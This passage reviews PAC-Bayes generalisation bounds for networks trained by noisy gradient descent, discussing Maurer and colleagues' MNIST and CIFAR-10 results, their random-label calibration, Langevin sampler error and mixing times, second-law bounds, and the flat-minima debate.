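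These are the results for true labels. The last column contains a correction factor, explained below, by which the researchers multiplied the area.

| Data and network | Bound at β = 1,000 | Bound at β = 64,000 | Test error at β = 64,000 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.177 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.77 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.055 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet-5) | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.08 |
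| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.291 | 0.227 | 0.172 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.178 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (VGG-16) | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.18 |

On both datasets, the bound at β = 1,000 ranks the three networks in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000. This supports the argument about high temperatures, though three networks per dataset is a small sample. The bounds at β = 64,000 also lie above the test errors of the same networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without added noise. Maurer and colleagues suggest that their guarantees may extend to this kind of training, but call the evidence preliminary.

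They also trained on all of MNIST, with the ten digits as separate classes, to compare their bounds with those of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who in 2021 trained the same architectures to have good PAC-Bayes bounds. The rows "quad", "lambda" and "classic" correspond to objectives derived from such bounds, and "bbb" to one from Bayesian training.

| Training method | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound | Convolutional: test error | Convolutional: bound |
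|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer and colleagues | 0.0338 | 0.2470 | 0.0182 | 0.2025 |
| quad | 0.0921 | 0.3155 | 0.0513 | 0.2165 |
| lambda | 0.0732 | 0.3275 | 0.0397 | 0.2202 |
| classic | 0.1411 | 0.3304 | 0.0869 | 0.2277 |
| bbb | 0.0293 | 0.5516 | 0.0154 | 0.3645 |

The networks of Maurer and colleagues have the lowest bounds, and only bbb has lower test errors. Their bounds are still seven and eleven times their test errors. The comparison is also uneven, because the older bounds are certified to hold with a stated probability and the new ones are not.

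### Calibration against random labels

A rigorous version of the new bounds would add to the area several terms for the errors of the sampler. Those terms are far too large to be useful, so Maurer and colleagues leave them out and rescale the area instead:

1. They train the network on the same inputs with random labels and estimate the area. In binary classification the true error rate is known to be 1/2.
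2. They find the smallest factor that, applied to this area, keeps the bound at or above 1/2 at every temperature.
3. They multiply the area for the true labels by the same factor.

This method uses no test data. It assumes that the sampler distorts both areas in the same proportion, or more precisely that the ratio of the two areas equals the ratio of the two relative entropies to the prior. Maurer and colleagues sketch a justification of this assumption for Bayesian linear regression as β → ∞, where the part of each quantity that depends on the labels stays constant while the rest grows like log β. But both ratios tend to 1 in this limit, and the method is only of interest when they are well below 1.

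The calibration may also underestimate the relative entropy for both kinds of label. By PAC-Bayes theory, the relative entropy for random labels is, on most samples, at least large enough to put the bound at 1/2, but it may be larger. Choosing the smallest factor that works treats this minimum as the exact value.

Every factor they report lies between 0.08 and 0.89, so the correction always lowers the bound. For LeNet-5, removing the factor of 0.08 would raise the bound from 0.038 to about 0.37 if the training error was zero, or to about 0.19 if it was 1%. Repeating the two-layer experiments with ten random seeds changed the factor by only about 0.02, so it is stable, though it could still be wrong. The best evidence for the method is that the calibrated bound lay above the test error in every case they tried. They describe its tightness as a purely experimental finding, so 0.247 and 0.2025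 are predictions that could turn out too low.

### How noisy gradient descent approximates the Gibbs posterior

The sampler behind these experiments changes the weights in small steps. With step size η and a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σ, each step is

θ ← θ − η[gradient of r(θ) + θ/(βσ²)] + √(2η/β) × standard normal noise.

The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the term θ/(βσ²) pulls them towards the centre of the prior, and the noise spreads them out. As the step size goes to zero, this becomes Langevin diffusion. The Gibbs posterior is its stationary distribution, so once the weights have that distribution, they keep it. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) saves time by computing the gradient on a small random part of the sample. The loss has to be differentiable, so in practice a smooth substitute replaces the 0–1 loss.

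Finite steps change the stationary distribution. If the energy is kθ²/2 in one dimension and the prior is very wide, the Gibbs posterior has variance 1/(βk). The sampler settles at

1/(βk(1 − ηk/2)),

which is 5% too large at ηk = 0.1, twice too large at ηk = 1, and infinite at ηk = 2. Step sizes must therefore be small compared with one over the sharpest curvature. The excess variance also raises the mean training loss, so this error inflates the area.

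The second problem is time, and small steps make it worse. In a direction where the loss is flat, only the pull of the prior removes the weights' dependence on their starting point, and this takes about βσ²/η steps. With the values that Maurer and colleagues used on MNIST, σ = 5 and η = 0.01, that comes to 160 million steps at β = 64,000. They ended each run when a slow running average of the training loss stopped falling, after at least 4,000 steps. This rule cannot detect slow movement in flat directions, because the loss does not change there. Crossing a ridge between two minima takes even longer. The time grows like exp(βh), where h is the height of the ridge, and for h = 0.01 this factor is e^640 at β = 64,000.

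*Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) gave the first finite-time guarantees of this type for learning with non-convex losses. The paper splits the expected excess of the true risk over R_inf into three parts. The first is the difference in true risk between the SGLD output and a draw from the Gibbs posterior. The second is the difference between true and empirical risk for the Gibbs posterior, which is of order (β + d)²/(λ* n), where d is the number of weights and λ* is the spectral gap, the rate at which the diffusion converges to the Gibbs posterior. The third is the amount by which the posterior's mean empirical risk exceeds R_inf. To bound the third part, the proof uses the basic inequality E r_min ≤ R_inf to replace R_inf by E r_min, which can only increase the difference, and the result is of order d(log β)/β.

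The guarantee gives no useful bound for practical networks. With d = 392,500 weights, n = 8,000 and λ* = 1, the expression (β + d)²/(λ*n) is about 19 million. But λ* is not 1, and Raginsky and colleagues can only show in general that 1/λ* is at most exponential in β + d. They note that exponential growth in β is unavoidable when there are several local minima. For this general case they suggest β of order log n, which makes the excess risk fall like 1/log n, and log n is only about 9 at n = 8,000.

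Later results have better constants but the same weakness. Maurer and colleagues use a theorem of Vempala and Wibisono that bounds the relative entropy between the sampler's distribution and the Gibbs posterior. The theorem assumes a log-Sobolev inequality, another condition that makes the diffusion converge exponentially fast. Even if all the unknown constants in the bound were 1, their smallest network would need steps of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the bound to distinguish the mean training error at β from that at 2β. They used steps about 30,000 times larger.

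### Bounds that hold throughout training

*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) bounds the generalisation gap at every moment of training, whether or not the weights have come close to the Gibbs posterior.

Their argument uses a general form of the second law of thermodynamics. Let p_t be the distribution of the weights at time t, and suppose the Gibbs posterior π_β is stationary. Applying the same random step to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart, so KL(p_t, π_β) never increases with t.

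1. Start training from the prior. Then KL(p_t, π_β) ≤ KL(π, π_β) = βπ(r) + log Z, where π(r) is the mean empirical risk before training.
2. By the formula for the density of π_β, KL(p_t, π) = KL(p_t, π_β) − βp_t(r) − log Z.
3. Adding the two cancels log Z and gives KL(p_t, π) ≤ β[π(r) − p_t(r)] ≤ βπ(r).

Putting this into a PAC-Bayes bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the mean true risk at time t exceeds the mean empirical risk by at most

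√((βπ(r) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

The training loss may differ from the loss used for testing, in which case π(r) is the mean training loss at the start of training. Neither the number of weights nor the training time appears in the bound. The weight decay has to match the initial distribution of the weights, but it is weak because it is divided by β. Harel and colleagues found that it had little effect in experiments.

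Because the bound covers all labels, however, it is still subject to the limit at β = n. For a starting loss of 1/2, n = 8,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.16 at β = 800 and 0.50 at β = 8,000. On several small binary problems, including versions of MNIST and of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Harel and colleagues could choose β so that the training error plus the bound was slightly below 1/2. They also note that noise reduces the difference between training and test error, but may do so by raising the training error. This is useful when the labels are unlearnable, because the high training error is then a warning.

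Maurer and colleagues sharpen the argument by keeping track of how far training has progressed. Let f be the ratio KL(p_t, π_β)/KL(π, π_β), which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 if the process converges. Then

KL(p_t, π) ≤ f × βπ(r) + (1 − f) × (area from 0 to β).

At the start of training, this area is the rectangle under the initial training error, as in Harel and colleagues' bound. If training converges, it shrinks to the area under the curve, which can be small at any β when the labels are easy to learn. But claiming any of this improvement requires knowing that f is below 1 by a definite amount, which again depends on convergence. Without convergence, the remaining bound is vacuous above β = n.

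The second law can also help show that training succeeds. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, prove that the expected training loss of a sufficiently wide network under Langevin diffusion falls exponentially to a floor. They avoid using a log-Sobolev inequality because its constant typically gets exponentially worse as the temperature falls. Their theorem requires β to be at least of order n and the width to be at least of order βn, up to logarithmic factors, so for 8,000 examples each layer would need tens of millions of units. The floor is low only when β is well above n, where the bound of Harel and colleagues gives no useful guarantee. Tsipory and colleagues assume only that the labels are bounded, so the theorem also covers random labels, and the low training loss it guarantees is therefore no evidence of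 a low true risk.

### Flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber suggested in 1997 that networks generalise well when they sit in a wide minimum of the training loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Later experiments by Keskar and others made the idea popular. Maurer's bound gives it some support, since the penalty falls as the prior mass of good fits increases, and wide minima contribute most of that mass.

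Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that one can make a wide minimum narrow without changing the function the network computes. For example, a single ReLU unit with input weight w > 0 and output weight a outputs a × max(0, wx), which depends on the weights only through their product aw. The settings a = w = 1 and a = 100, w = 0.01 therefore give the same function. But if the training loss is (aw − 1)², its largest curvature at these minima is 2(a² + w²), which is 4 for the first setting and about 20,000 for the second. So curvature at a point cannot by itself determine the true risk.

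Maurer replies that anyone who changes the coordinates of the weight space has to transform the prior with them. If a region becomes a thousand times narrower in the new coordinates, its prior density becomes a thousand times higher, so its prior mass stays the same. This reply is correct as a defence of his bound. The learning coefficient λ doesn't change with the coordinates either, because its definition also uses prior mass.

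The reply doesn't quite meet the ReLU example, where both settings exist in the same coordinates under the same prior. What protects the bound there is that it adds up the mass of all settings with low training loss. The curvature at any one of them doesn't enter. (With a standard normal prior on both weights, the density at the sharp setting is lower by a factor of about e^5,000, so it adds next to nothing to the total.)

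The bound therefore supports less than the popular idea that wide minima generalize better. Two networks drawn from the same Gibbs posterior with the same training error get the same bound, even if one is in a wide minimum and the other in a narrow one. The draw from the narrow minimum is just less likely. Width affects the bound only through a total over all minima, and how much each minimum adds to that total depends on the prior. For the Gaussian prior with σ = 5 and 392,500 weights, nearly all the prior mass lies close to a sphere of radius 3,100, so a basin near the origin would contribute almost nothing to the total, however wide it looked.

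The claim about random labels is better supported. The prior mass of perfect fits averages 2^(−n) for coin-flip labels, so their minima are narrow in total for every architecture and prior. Whether real labels have much wider minima is an empirical question, and the faster fall of the training error in Maurer and colleagues' experiments is evidence that they do.

A narrow minimum can still generalise well. If 10⁻²⁰ of the prior consists of copies of one perfect classifier, that classifier's training and test errors are both zero. Shrinking that fraction narrows the minimum without changing either error. Showing that small prior mass does harm would require lower bounds on the true risk. Maurer lists these as future work, and the elementary one he mentions applies only when the prior mass of hypotheses with low true risk is exponentially small in β.
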